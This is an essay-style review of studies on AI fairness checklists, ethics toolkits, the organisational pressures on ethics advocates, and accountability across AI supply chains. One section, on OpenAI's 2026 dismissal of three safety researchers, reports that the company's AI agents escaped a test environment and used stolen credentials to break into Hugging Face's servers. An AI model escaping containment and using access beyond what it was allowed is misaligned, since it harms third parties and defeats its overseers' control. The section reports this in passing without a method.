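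The study began with 14 interviews about how people dealt with fairness and what they wanted from a checklist. The interviewers showed them a surgical checklist but no AI checklist, to avoid suggesting answers. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a fairness checklist with between six and fourteen items for each of six stages, from envisioning a system to changing it after launch. Thirty-eight practitioners then discussed the draft in 27 workshops of 90 minutes each, over two rounds. They stuck notes beside items they wanted to change, and coloured dots on those they expected to be especially easy or difficult for their team. In the second round, they also reacted to storyboards of a checklist succeeding or failing in a company, and drew their own. The researchers revised the checklist after each round.

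The practitioners described fairness work that depended on chance and on a few committed people. One said that an engineer would occasionally notice something that looked unfair, and colleagues would then discuss it and find a fix. Others said that people learned of problems because they sat near each other or met in a hallway. Those who cared about fairness had no set moment for raising a concern, so they had to interrupt, at some risk to their careers, and one participant described being "this annoying squeaky wheel".

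Many hoped that a checklist would make the interruption part of the job. One explained that when a team has more priorities than time, the first things to go "are the ones that aren't official processes". Another recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems for disabled users, but said that such problems now stop a release. In Strauss's terms, they wanted the company to make implicit articulation work explicit by scheduling it and making somebody responsible for it.

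Participants felt strongly that the checklist had to match the way their teams already worked. Many ethics checklists have a section for each principle, such as privacy or fairness, but teams do not work through principles one at a time. Madaio and colleagues therefore arranged theirs by stage of development, and asked participants where they already paused to review their work. Most could name such a pause for every stage. Items about asking affected people for their views and checking fairness after launch were still hard to place. Teams lacked the money, time and sometimes a method to ask affected people. After launch, they typically went on measuring speed, revenue and user numbers, but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand.

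Several participants worried that a checklist would suggest that a team could guarantee fairness by following a procedure. One compared it to security checklists, which had led people to think they were safe once they had ticked everything. Another said any item requiring a specific number would be "easy to game". The final version contains no numerical limits. Its items use verbs such as "scrutinize", and teams have to define their own criteria for fairness. In Schmidt's terms, the checklist is a map rather than a script. This probably makes it harder to game, but it leaves each team with more articulation work than a list of limits would. The team has to agree on what fairness means for its product before it can test anything.

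The study is good evidence of how these practitioners saw their work and what they wanted, but much weaker evidence that a checklist gives advocates more influence, since participants were commenting on a draft and imagining its use. The researchers also recruited them through AI mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably favoured people interested in fairness.

### What practitioners change and whom they need

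In the 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations, mostly large technology companies, to adapt the same checklist. In interviews of about an hour, each practitioner described a recent project, adapted the checklist to it while thinking aloud, and sketched the process as a storyboard. Three had already used the checklist and one had used Deon. Seven had never used a checklist at work, so much of what they described was what they expected to do.

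Their changes solved real problems, but most of them could also weaken the checklist.

| Change | What it would gain | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add the rules of a particular field, such as US law on health data | Items become relevant to the product | Legal duties may crowd out questions that no law covers |
| Skip stages that do not apply | The team saves time | The team alone judges what applies |
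| Regroup the items by theme | Related tasks come together | Others find it harder to compare the team with those that kept the six stages |
| Fold the items into the existing privacy review | People face one review instead of two | Fairness may get attention only where it overlaps with privacy |
| Turn the items into tasks in project software | Each task has an owner and a date | A question closes for good once someone marks the task as done |

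The last change is especially awkward because project software mostly suits tasks that a team completes once, while a fairness test needs repeating whenever the model or its users change.

Turning an item into a task can also change its meaning. One practitioner loved the question of who would gain or lose power through a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" The routing team might turn the question into a check that customers can still reach a person by telephone if the system misdirects them. This task is useful and someone can finish it by Friday, but it assumes that the company will route enquiries automatically, an assumption the original question would have let people challenge.

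Most of the practitioners thought product or project managers should lead the adaptation, because those managers already handled legal and compliance matters. The managers would need data scientists to tell them which items applied. Fewer practitioners mentioned experts from outside the team. One who worked on a health system wanted clinicians, nurses and even the person who does the billing to take part. Many practitioners were unsure who would own the adapted checklist or decide whether a team had properly completed an item. One said the checklist might never develop further without a clear owner.

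Practitioners also found that adapting the checklist could be useful in itself. One team spent part of its half-day opening meeting on an ethics checklist and discussed when a model should include data on race or gender. If the aim is to measure how a policy affects different groups, leaving these data out would hide the effect. When someone later questioned their inclusion, colleagues could refer to that conversation instead of starting the discussion again. Another practitioner thought the main benefit of a checklist was the awareness people developed after going through it a few times, rather than the completed document.

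If they are right, a company that gives each team a tailored checklist would save time but lose some of the benefit. The interviews cannot show whether this is true, because Madaio and colleagues did not observe teams at work or measure whether those that adapted a checklist found more problems. They recommend studies that follow teams over time.

### The work that toolkits leave to their users

Asking affected people for their views was one of the hardest items to fit into a team's schedule. Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill analysed 27 toolkits for *Seeing Like a Toolkit* and found little help with this. In May and June 2021, they searched recent research papers and then Google, using phrases that a practitioner might type, such as "AI fairness toolkit". They found 57 candidates and removed 30, for example because the toolkit was for classroom use, offered no specific guidance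 or showed little sign of use. Technology companies had produced or helped to produce 16 of the remaining toolkits, and 11 of the 27 included open-source code.

The researchers first coded each toolkit by its source, audience, goals and references to the stages of machine learning. Each researcher then read a third of the toolkits closely, looking for passages on how the toolkit described ethics, whom it mentioned as users or as people affected, what work it required, and what it assumed about the user's organisation. They put the passages on a shared online whiteboard and grouped them into themes.

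Most of the toolkits' makers assumed that a data scientist or a small technical team would do the work and have the power to act on the results. Many described fairness as a social as well as a technical problem, but supplied mainly technical help. They urged users to involve communities, customers or advocacy groups without explaining how to find these people, what to ask them or what to do if they objected to the whole project. For instance, Microsoft's guide to holding a "community jury" recommended a neutral researcher to make sure everyone was heard, but did not explain what would make a researcher neutral.

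The makers also wrote little about disagreement inside a company. IDEO's ethics cards state that any team member should be able to call for a pause when something feels wrong, but the cards cannot give an employee that permission. Only one toolkit, Design Ethically, included material on how employees could organise to gain more influence. Unlike most of the toolkits, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit was for community groups, and it contained questions for them to ask officials and suppliers.

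According to *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, part of this pattern arises because toolkit makers leave out local detail so that different organisations can use the same toolkit. Users then have to put the detail back, but the makers mostly have engineers in mind, who may have no training in this work. The missing guidance therefore concerns articulation work more than testing.

The analysis covers what toolkits contained in 2021, not what people did with them. An experienced manager may know how to find an advocacy group without instructions. Toolkits also change. Fairlearn, one of those in the sample, later added guidance on social science concepts. The researchers chose the 27 toolkits for variety, so the proportions do not describe toolkits in general.

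Even fairness researchers tend to drop the parts of their work that need the most arranging. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe about their research in 2022. Most had taken part in the same EU-funded project on fair AI. Many wanted more contact with social scientists or with people affected by AI systems, but few had managed much.

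Fahimi and colleagues explain this with the idea of a "doable" problem, which the sociologist Joan Fujimura developed in studies of cancer research. A problem is doable when the experiment, the laboratory and the wider social world fit together. To test an AI system with the people it affects, a researcher needs participants and a sound method, a laboratory with enough staff and grant time, and journals, funders and partners that value the result. A study that needs only a public data set and a standard fairness measure takes much less arranging.

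The interviews show how research with users gets scaled back. One researcher said that projects typically ended before real users had tried the software. Another wanted to test people's views of a system but asked colleagues to stand in for its users. A professor sent doctoral students with no formal training to do "short ethnographic studies" at partner organisations. These lasted several days, whereas ethnographers usually spend much longer at a site. Researchers who study science call such improvisation tinkering. It may be better than no contact with users, but colleagues from the same laboratory are unlikely to have the difficulties that worry people outside it.

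Some choices had reasons other than a shortage of time. One of the professors thought computer scientists should concentrate on distortions in data and leave political questions to others. Another described a bank that could have had several credit models, each predicting default over a different period, but would not pay to build and maintain them.

Ten interviews are a small sample, and academics face different pressures from product teams, but the product teams in the 2020 study had trouble with the same kind of work. A team short of time will probably keep the items that its data and software already support and drop those that need other people. In the routing example, the team keeps the comparison of age groups because the software does it automatically, but does not hold the conversations with second-language customers.

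### The case for open adaptation

A company could go further and let practitioners assemble their own tools. Gray, Obi and colleagues (2024), in *Building an Ethics-Focused Action Plan*, tried this in six three-hour online workshops. Thirteen practitioners and 13 students with some industry experience took part, and the two groups met separately. The researchers had broken seven existing ethics methods into 73 "building blocks". In one of these methods, the Ethical Contract, a team writes down who is responsible for what, agrees on three ethical objectives and signs the result. Participants could use any of these steps without the others.

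Each participant began with an ethical problem from their own work. They spent ten minutes choosing blocks in a virtual shop, then half an hour combining them into a plan. A partner then helped them consider how the plan would need to change in a different setting. Some wanted to make colleagues more aware of ethics, some to change a process at work, and others to fix a small but urgent problem. Participants often restated the problem to make it manageable. Many said afterwards that they had felt hopeless before and could now see changes they could make.

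Starting from a real problem avoids the question of what a general item means for this team. It also gives people a reason to use the result. But Gray and colleagues analysed the plans and recordings from the workshops, so they could not tell whether people still followed their plans when the next deadline came. Restating a problem may also narrow it. And people can only start from problems they have noticed. The routing team believed that its system worked equally well for everyone, so it would have had no reason to build a plan around second-language speakers.

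Aviation provides older evidence for adaptation. After several airline crashes in the 1980s in which crews had misused checklists, researchers studied how pilots used them. As Madaio and colleagues recount, aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines rarely adjusted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, or ran several together, and so missed critical actions. People may therefore change a badly fitting checklist anyway, through private shortcuts that nobody has reviewed. The researchers recommended letting airlines adapt the contents but giving crews a set way to go through them, such as having the co-pilot read out each item and the pilot confirm it.

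Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan make a similar argument about law. They studied how companies handle privacy and found that broad legislation can be productive because employees have to work out what it requires. This may give the employees who interpret it a larger role. Madaio and colleagues suggest that ethics tools could benefit from the same "positive ambiguity". Several of the computer scientists in the European interviews wanted firmer standards, but Fahimi and colleagues suspect that standards could make it harder for people who understand fairness differently to cooperate.

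### The case for a fixed core

Local changes can remove a question that matters later. Madaio and colleagues cite a case involving Data Cards, which are structured summaries of data sets. A team adapted the template for one data set, then reused its version for another that it believed to be similar. The adapted version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second data set. This team wasn't trying to avoid a difficult question, but a team that wants to release its product on time will be more tempted to find an item irrelevant.

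Adaptation also makes results hard to compare. Suppose four teams have each written their own version of the fairness item, and their systems all have the same test results as the routing system, which misdirected 15% of second-language speakers and 3.5% of other customers.

| The team's version | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The overall error rate must be below 5% | 4.1% | Pass |
| Age groups may differ by at most five percentage points | Almost no difference | Pass |
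| Language groups may differ by at most five percentage points | 11.5 points | Fail |
| No language group may have more than twice the error rate of another | 4.3 times | Fail |

All four systems treat customers identically, but a director who saw only the outcomes would conclude that two of them had a problem and might praise the two teams that had looked less carefully.

A fixed core would reduce this. It would be safer for the core to require evidence, such as the groups each team tested and the error rate for each group, than to set numerical limits. With numerical limits, teams could aim for the numbers, as practitioners feared in 2020, and a limit that suits a system for routing enquiries may be far too loose for one that detects cancer. If the core required evidence, each team could still set its own limits, but the director would see that two of them had never looked at language.

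Some teams cannot answer even a modest set of core questions. A consultant may have no access to a system after handing it to a client, and a team that uses another company's model may know nothing about its training data. These teams need to be able to answer "we cannot find out", which is more informative to a reviewer than a blank or an invented answer.

Madaio and colleagues leave open how far people can adapt a tool before it no longer reflects its designers' intentions. None of these studies compared a fixed core with open adaptation in working teams, so the only basis for choosing between them is argument and scattered cases. These suggest treating additions and removals differently. An unnecessary extra item takes up some of the team's time, and the team will probably notice. Removing an item saves time at once but may harm customers the team never meets. It therefore makes sense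 to let teams add and reword items freely, but have them keep removed items visible, with the reasons for removal. With the Data Card, such a note would have let the team check whether the reason still held for the second data set.

Language models make this more pressing because they can draft a tailored checklist from a project's documents in minutes, which makes it easier to customise the list and also easier to leave things out. Most of the articulation work remains, since a manager still has to agree to lend the analyst and the release meeting still has to be postponed.

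## Authority, time and personal risk in the organisation

Whether another manager lends the routing team an analyst depends on things a checklist can't settle, such as that manager's own targets, the release date and whether anyone senior wants to know the result. Writers on ethics tools call this the organisational context, a term broad enough to cover almost anything. In the closest studies, it consists of five conditions: who may delay a release, what the company measures and rewards, how much time people have, who bears the consequences of objecting, and how often management reorganises the teams. Any of these can determine whether the routing team tests its system with second-language speakers.

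| Condition | How it can lead to neglect of the test | How it can lead to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Who may delay a release | Nobody who sees a bad result can act on it, so looking seems pointless | A reviewer can hold the launch until the results arrive |
| What the company measures and rewards | The engineer's appraisal depends on how many enquiries the system handles | The appraisal also counts the error rate for the worst-served group |
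| Free time | Other tasks already fill every day before the launch | The project plan sets aside three days for testing |
| The cost of objecting | The engineer who raises the problem becomes known as difficult | A required form asks the question, so nobody has to volunteer it |
| Reorganisation | The manager who promised the analyst moves to another division | The promise is in writing and the successor keeps it |

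The conditions also depend on each other. Three free days are of little use if nobody has the authority to act on the result, and a reviewer who can stop a launch may hesitate if the last person who did so missed a promotion.

### Moral stress in a city government

An organisation can provide time, training and official support for an ethics tool and still make work harder for the people who use it. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) examines a large European city that had adopted a manifesto on the responsible use of data five years earlier. The city's in-house ethics experts had created a toolkit of workshop materials for its technical teams. One researcher worked alongside two teams for five weeks in late 2023 and joined meetings online before and after. The study draws on 13 interviews, 30 team meetings and 15 other sessions, and focuses on the five-person team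 that kept using the toolkit.

In the workshop, a team states what its project is for and whom it should help, then connects the project to the manifesto's values. It rates itself on each value, lists the risks that go with low scores, and chooses ways to reduce them. The worksheet ends with a summary for the team to cut off and hang by its desks.

The team planned its work in three-week blocks and took tasks only from a shared list. One member, whom the researchers call Nadine, was the "Ethics Owner" and turned ideas from the workshops into entries on that list. The team was building a route planner for people with mobility impairments. When the workshop suggested considering a user with more complicated needs, Nadine wrote this up as a task and added that a designer should take part, because she worried that somebody would forget. This articulation work made her responsible for moral judgements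 on the whole team's behalf. She disliked the title and said it felt "heavy". Her colleagues helped by reviewing one another's work and discussing their doubts openly.

The team had less support from the rest of the city government. Senior managers wanted an internal version of ChatGPT, and team members kept asking what it was for. The city's lawyers dealt with legal compliance, but the workshops had taught the team to notice problems that broke no law. The project manager described proposals that could satisfy every regulation while "your gut feeling says that it's not a great idea". The team therefore felt responsible for judging which worries to raise, but it lacked the authority to settle them, so a manager would eventually have to decide.

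Other worries concerned the public. The team had built a computer vision model to measure how much of a pavement was free for wheelchairs. It then realised that the model could also find badly parked bicycles and misplaced flower pots, and that the city could use it to fine people without making the pavements any easier to use. Nadine worried that if the route planner helped people avoid inaccessible streets, other departments might feel less pressure to repair them.

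Rattay and colleagues call the resulting anxiety and frustration moral stress, a term from research on management and nursing for the unrest people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. This team became more aware of problems, and much of its distress came from seeing problems it had no power to solve. This casts doubt on the idea that ethics tools mainly need to raise awareness.

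Rattay and colleagues suggest that moral stress may also cause people to abandon ethics tools. Nursing research has found that people under such stress avoid morally difficult situations or leave their jobs. But the team in the city kept using the toolkit, so its case cannot show that stress makes teams stop. The researchers identified the stress while analysing their notes, and did not measure it or compare the team with one that never used the toolkit. The study is stronger evidence that a toolkit can do what its makers hoped and still create a burden nobody planned for.

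### Launch dates and the people who set them

Interviews had already shown that ethics workers in companies tend to have little authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because companies employed them to change how teams built products but left them to win each change by persuasion.

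Product teams were mostly friendly and agreed that fairness mattered, but said they had to get to launch. Product managers controlled the schedule, so they decided whether anyone had time for a fairness test. Many teams consulted the ethics workers only after training a model, when a serious objection meant rushed work or a delay. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president was willing to back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

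One director who worked outside ethics said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because each product team had its own standards and reviewed its own launches. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it somewhat supports the awareness explanation, since managers cannot make time for a tool or team they have never heard of.

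A few of the 25, however, said their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee had to approve any product the assessment classed as a "sensitive use". This is closer to what Schmidt calls a script, with a clear trigger and people who can refuse approval. Others thought a checklist could help in a similar way by alerting an expert who could then talk to the team, though it would not fix a product by itself.

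Some people who use ethics tools have no official time for them. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova et al. (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven were volunteering for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was being prepared for release. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and the participants had recommended one another, so the share of volunteers may be very different now. A volunteer who wants to use a toolkit that takes two days has to fit it around the work the company pays them to do.

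Rakova et al. also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. Such a veto would ensure that a failed test had consequences. It would also let one person's mistaken objection end a useful project, which is a reason for companies to prefer a committee.

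### Targets and reorganisations

Companies also weigh a test result against the figures they already watch. They often have a "North Star" metric, a single measure such as revenue or monthly users that every team tries to raise. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had been an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and the company continued to favour engagement. So the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to change the product, and the data they needed were hard to obtain.

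Appraisals can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Most practitioners Rakova et al. interviewed said their organisations had no measures of the effect of responsible AI work. People who volunteered for this work had trouble explaining it in their performance reviews. If the engineer on the routing team spends three days testing with second-language speakers and finds nothing wrong, the appraisal may show only three days without new features.

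Ethics workers have tried two ways around this. Some turn fairness into a number, which engineers welcome. When one interviewee recommended a fairness toolkit, the engineers asked what threshold to meet: "Is it 80%? 85%?" With a threshold, they know when they have finished, but they could not learn from the toolkit which figure would be fair for their product.

Others avoid naming the subject. One ethics worker rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This could work well for the routing system, because customers whose enquiries go to the wrong department write again, which costs the company money. It is less promising when the harm is profitable or falls on people who are not customers.

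Reorganisations can undo what ethics workers have achieved by persuading colleagues. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Ethics workers relied on knowing whom to ask and who had influence in each team, so they had to start again whenever management moved people. Reorganisations also make it more important to record why a team removed an item from its checklist, because the people who decided may soon be working elsewhere.

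### Who may criticise, and how

In the Microsoft studies of fairness checklists, some practitioners hoped that an official list would protect the individual advocates who raised concerns. It may do so for the concerns it includes. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to concerns that are not on the list. They recruited 16 people in four existing groups: three teams from two companies, and a collective of activists. Each group spent 90 minutes playing a card game about how AI products might go wrong. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the players individually and asked how the game differed from their usual discussions of ethics.

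Company participants said that colleagues kept discussions within "scope". A team can call a concern out of scope, and so decline to deal with it, without denying it. One participant recalled somebody raising the climate impact of large language models in a big meeting, where it fell on "deaf ears" because the company had told staff to use the models. Engineers sometimes dismissed a possible harm as an "edge case" that would never happen. Another participant found that internal ethics tools focused more on narrow questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, than on the product's effects on society. A team can therefore complete a checklist conscientiously and treat it as a reason not to discuss anything else.

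People also considered who was in the room. Some spoke more freely in the game because their boss was absent. One would mention worker exploitation to peers but not in front of managers. Another had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was saving her disagreement for the matters she felt most strongly about. A woman without an engineering background said she doubted her own judgement when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed to be wrong. But members of one team that played with its manager said they could speak freely, partly because they had all worked on ethics and regarded one another as peers.

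All the groups had discussed AI ethics before, and many other teams were reluctant to give the researchers access because their work was sensitive. The study therefore probably leaves out the teams where such talk is hardest. It also relies on what people remembered about their ordinary meetings. Still, it helps explain how an item can go unchallenged when several people privately doubt the answer. Widder and colleagues concluded that the game was unlikely to change products directly but could help people find allies.

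People who speak up may put their careers at risk. A former employee told Ali and colleagues that calling loudly for a product to slow down was risky because it "was not built into the process". Another left a company after realising that he might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection, if a problem surfaced near a launch. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews may therefore omit people with worse experiences, as well as people with no complaints.

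Many designers choose a quieter approach. In *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021), Richmond Wong, who later co-wrote *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, described user experience (UX) professionals who criticised their companies' products in ways the companies already allowed. They might present a privacy problem as a business risk. They hoped that small everyday actions would gradually change the organisation. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports that AI ethics professionals can sometimes gain enough influence this way to introduce new practices and even change products, but warns against relying on these professionals without strong regulation. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* (2024) adds that isolated acts of soft resistance need to build into something larger, and that bigger changes may have to come from above.

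One designer's experience shows the limit of what colleagues can achieve by objecting. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes a woman he calls Francine, who worked for a business software company. She and her co-workers learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families at international borders and wanted help with the software. They drafted a letter explaining why they objected. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive answered, in effect, "do your job", and said that allowing refusals would "open a can of worms". The company hired an outside contractor, so Francine did not have to do the work, but the client still got help.

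### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees may say to outsiders whose job is to check the company's work. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute is connected to an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

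OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". According to its statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not specify what information was involved. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also sent staff a memo.

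The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR" was his job, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to the letter, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

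The public evidence is not enough to show which account is right. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as security weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, even from a friendly evaluator. But an evaluator can learn little if every employee has to ask permission before answering a question.

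The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers wrote that if normal conduct had become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Both statements could be sincere. In Suchman's account, people have to work out what a rule means for the case in front of them, partly by watching what colleagues do without getting into trouble. A policy against sharing sensitive information may look clear on paper, while people who work with an evaluator every day may have come to interpret "sensitive" more loosely. The three may equally have broken a rule that everyone understood.

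The three researchers warn in their letter that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and no independent evidence is available. The worry is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding it. An employee might then withhold an honest but awkward answer to an evaluator's question. OpenAI could reduce this risk without publishing confidential details, for instance by giving staff examples of what they may and may not share with METR.

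### Market pressure and close study

Suchman followed people at a photocopier almost second by second. A critic could object that this method works for machines but misses power. A recording of the routing team's release meeting might never mention shareholders or rival companies, yet competition may be the main reason the meeting lasts 20 minutes and the team discusses fairness for two of them. One consultant whom Ali and colleagues interviewed blamed investors, arguing that a start-up that receives $500 million in venture capital to improve advertising will build something whether or not anybody needs it.

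A defender of close study can reply that people encounter such pressures as particular circumstances. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. The date passes to a product manager, who tells the ethics worker that there is no time for a test. A researcher with access to the company could observe each step. Rakova et al. allow for this view by drawing on the organisational theorist Wanda Orlikowski, who argued that job divisions, business strategies and regulations enable and constrain what people do, but also result from what people did earlier. The launch date feels fixed to the engineer, but people in the company chose it and could change it.

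This reply explains well how pressure arrives and why teams respond to it differently. Two product managers with the same deadline may make different decisions because only one of them answers to a reviewer. It explains less well why so many companies set similar deadlines. For that, a researcher has to compare companies, investors and laws, which even a perfect recording of one team would not make possible.

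Another weakness is that power can keep a subject from coming up at all. A recording of a meeting with managers present might show a calm discussion of privacy but not that one person had decided against mentioning worker exploitation. Widder and colleagues learned of such silences by talking to participants afterwards about what they would not say at work. Close study can therefore cover some of this power if researchers combine recordings with private interviews, though people may be as cautious with a researcher as with their boss.

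Francine's case is harder because the company could buy the same work elsewhere. A detailed study of her team would have recorded a partly successful objection, even though the client's project continued under a contractor. Researchers who want to know what a protest achieved have to follow the work beyond the team that protested.

### Infrastructures in place of more tools

Wong uses Francine's story to argue that researchers should stop concentrating on tools for individuals. Francine had recognised an ethical problem and spoken up, as many tools encourage people to do, but nothing happened to the client's project. Wong proposes creating infrastructures for ethics work instead. An infrastructure here means the social, political and technical arrangements that let a system function. The internet, for example, needs technical standards and laws as well as cables, and people to maintain them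 all.

Companies could redesign their procedures, starting with questions such as who takes part in a decision and how somebody can contest it. They could include ethics work in appraisals, which would help the volunteers whom Rakova et al. met. Activities such as the card game could openly aim to help employees find allies. Toolmakers could ask whether their intended users have the authority to do what the tool recommends, and whether it is safe for them to try.

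Laws and standards from outside the company can also help practitioners raise ethical questions. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists user experience experts among the people who should help assess risks. A designer in a company that follows the framework can cite it when asking to join a meeting. Practitioners have also added fairness questions to privacy assessments that the law already requires. Wong suggests that new laws and standards could be designed to create such opportunities, and that companies might have to tell investors about the risks of their AI products.

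These ideas address the five conditions more directly than another checklist would. A legal duty to test would survive a reorganisation, and an engineer who cites it takes less personal risk than one who appeals to conscience. However, Wong argues from examples and has not compared companies that adopted such arrangements with others that did not. A company's leaders can also weaken an internal procedure as easily as they can ignore a toolkit, since they decide who sits on the committee and whether its decisions are binding.

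Recording ethics work for appraisals can also put advocates at risk, because managers can then see who keeps raising objections. Wong therefore thinks some advocates are safer when their work stays less visible, though this makes it harder for the company to give them time or credit for it.

The proposal also leaves much of the market pressure in place. Wong acknowledges that most of the proposal works within existing institutions and does not directly try to change the wider economic system. But laws and industry standards can reach further than one company's procedures. If only Francine's employer had adopted a rule against such work, the client could have gone to another supplier, but a law covering the whole industry would have applied to the contractor too.

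## Located accountability: who answers for what was built

Francine's employer passed a client's work to a contractor, so the people who had objected to the work no longer had to answer for it. AI companies often divide work between firms. Suppose the company with the enquiry-routing system had bought it instead of building it. One firm trained the language model, a second adapted it to customer service, and the company connected it to its own departments. When the system misdirects second-language speakers, each of the three can truthfully say that it controlled only part of the result.

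Suchman (2002) discusses this problem in *Located accountabilities in technology production*, drawing on her experience at Xerox. The essay revises a 1994 paper and describes three positions that designers can take towards their work.

### Three positions for a designer

Designers who take the view from nowhere assume their training entitles them to define other people's problems, then deliver solutions to users they never meet. This suits a manufacturer that wants to sell the same product everywhere. Suchman thought this view also encouraged designers to ignore their own part in how a technology turns out, which makes it impossible to say who is responsible for what.

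Detached intimacy describes designers who are deeply involved with their profession and employer but cut off from the places where people use their products. Suchman drew on Ina Wagner's description of technical communities that attend to the parts of reality they already know how to handle and assume everyone shares their view. She also cited Gideon Kunda's study of a high-technology company whose managers used "corporate culture" to win engineers' voluntary commitment. Such engineers may care a great deal about their colleagues and the release date but leave their employer to answer for the product.

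Suchman's alternative, located accountability, comes from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway. Haraway's essay "Situated Knowledges" argued that everyone sees the world from a particular place, so people who claim to see everything from nowhere are hiding their own position. Haraway wanted people to be "answerable for what we learn how to see". Suchman added that designers should also answer for what they learn how to build.

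Suchman thought designers' limited knowledge made them personally responsible for their designs, though people usually offer it as an excuse. Her reasoning seems to be that if designers could see everything neutrally, a design would follow from the facts and nobody in particular would have chosen it. But each designer sees only a part, which depends on where they work and what they decide to look at. The design therefore contains their choices, and they should answer for those choices.

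This argument works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. An engineer who could not have known about a harm still has a good excuse for it, but one who knows their view is partial has a reason to ask what others can see and to tell them what nobody has checked. Limited knowledge can therefore add to a designer's duties even where it reduces the blame for a particular result. Suchman acknowledged that no single person in a large company answers for everything its employees jointly produce, and that people use this to avoid responsibility. She wanted designers to stop thinking that they control a technology and to ask at each step how to proceed responsibly.

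Suchman's own example is less tidy than the theory. She and her colleagues were designing technology for a large law firm, where lawyers said the staff who coded documents for a database did mindless work. The researchers watched the coders and found that the job took interpretation and judgement. They began to design a system with the coders' supervisor that would remove the tedium and leave the judgement to the staff. Then the firm's Director of Technology told them that senior managers might send the work to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the supervisor.

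They kept the secret. They also offered the director a progress report, checked with the supervisor that it described her operation fairly, and used it to explain what the firm would lose by outsourcing. The coders found savings of their own and kept their place in the firm, at least for a time. A critic could say the supervisor deserved to know her department was at risk. Readers can make that criticism because Suchman states what she knew, whom she told and what she withheld.

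Situated action describes how everyone acts, including a designer who has never thought about users, whereas located accountability is a demand that people can fail to meet. The two terms are easy to confuse, especially given the title of Haraway's essay, "Situated Knowledges". The action of the engineer who compared only age groups was situated, because the engineer was working things out in particular circumstances. To meet the demand, the engineer would also have to tell the reviewer which groups the team had compared and why it had stopped there.

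### AI made from other firms' parts

Software engineers divide a system into modules that hide their inner details, so that someone can change one part without understanding the rest. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, used Suchman's idea of located accountability to study how this division affects responsibility. They interviewed 27 people, all but one of them men, who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that preventing it was a job for someone else in the supply chain.

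One person who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer produces gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle of the chain had built a translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because it was open source, and he expected the client who deployed the service to deal with any bias. Further down, a technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users. He was also uneasy about relying on headsets from Facebook, which he did not trust.

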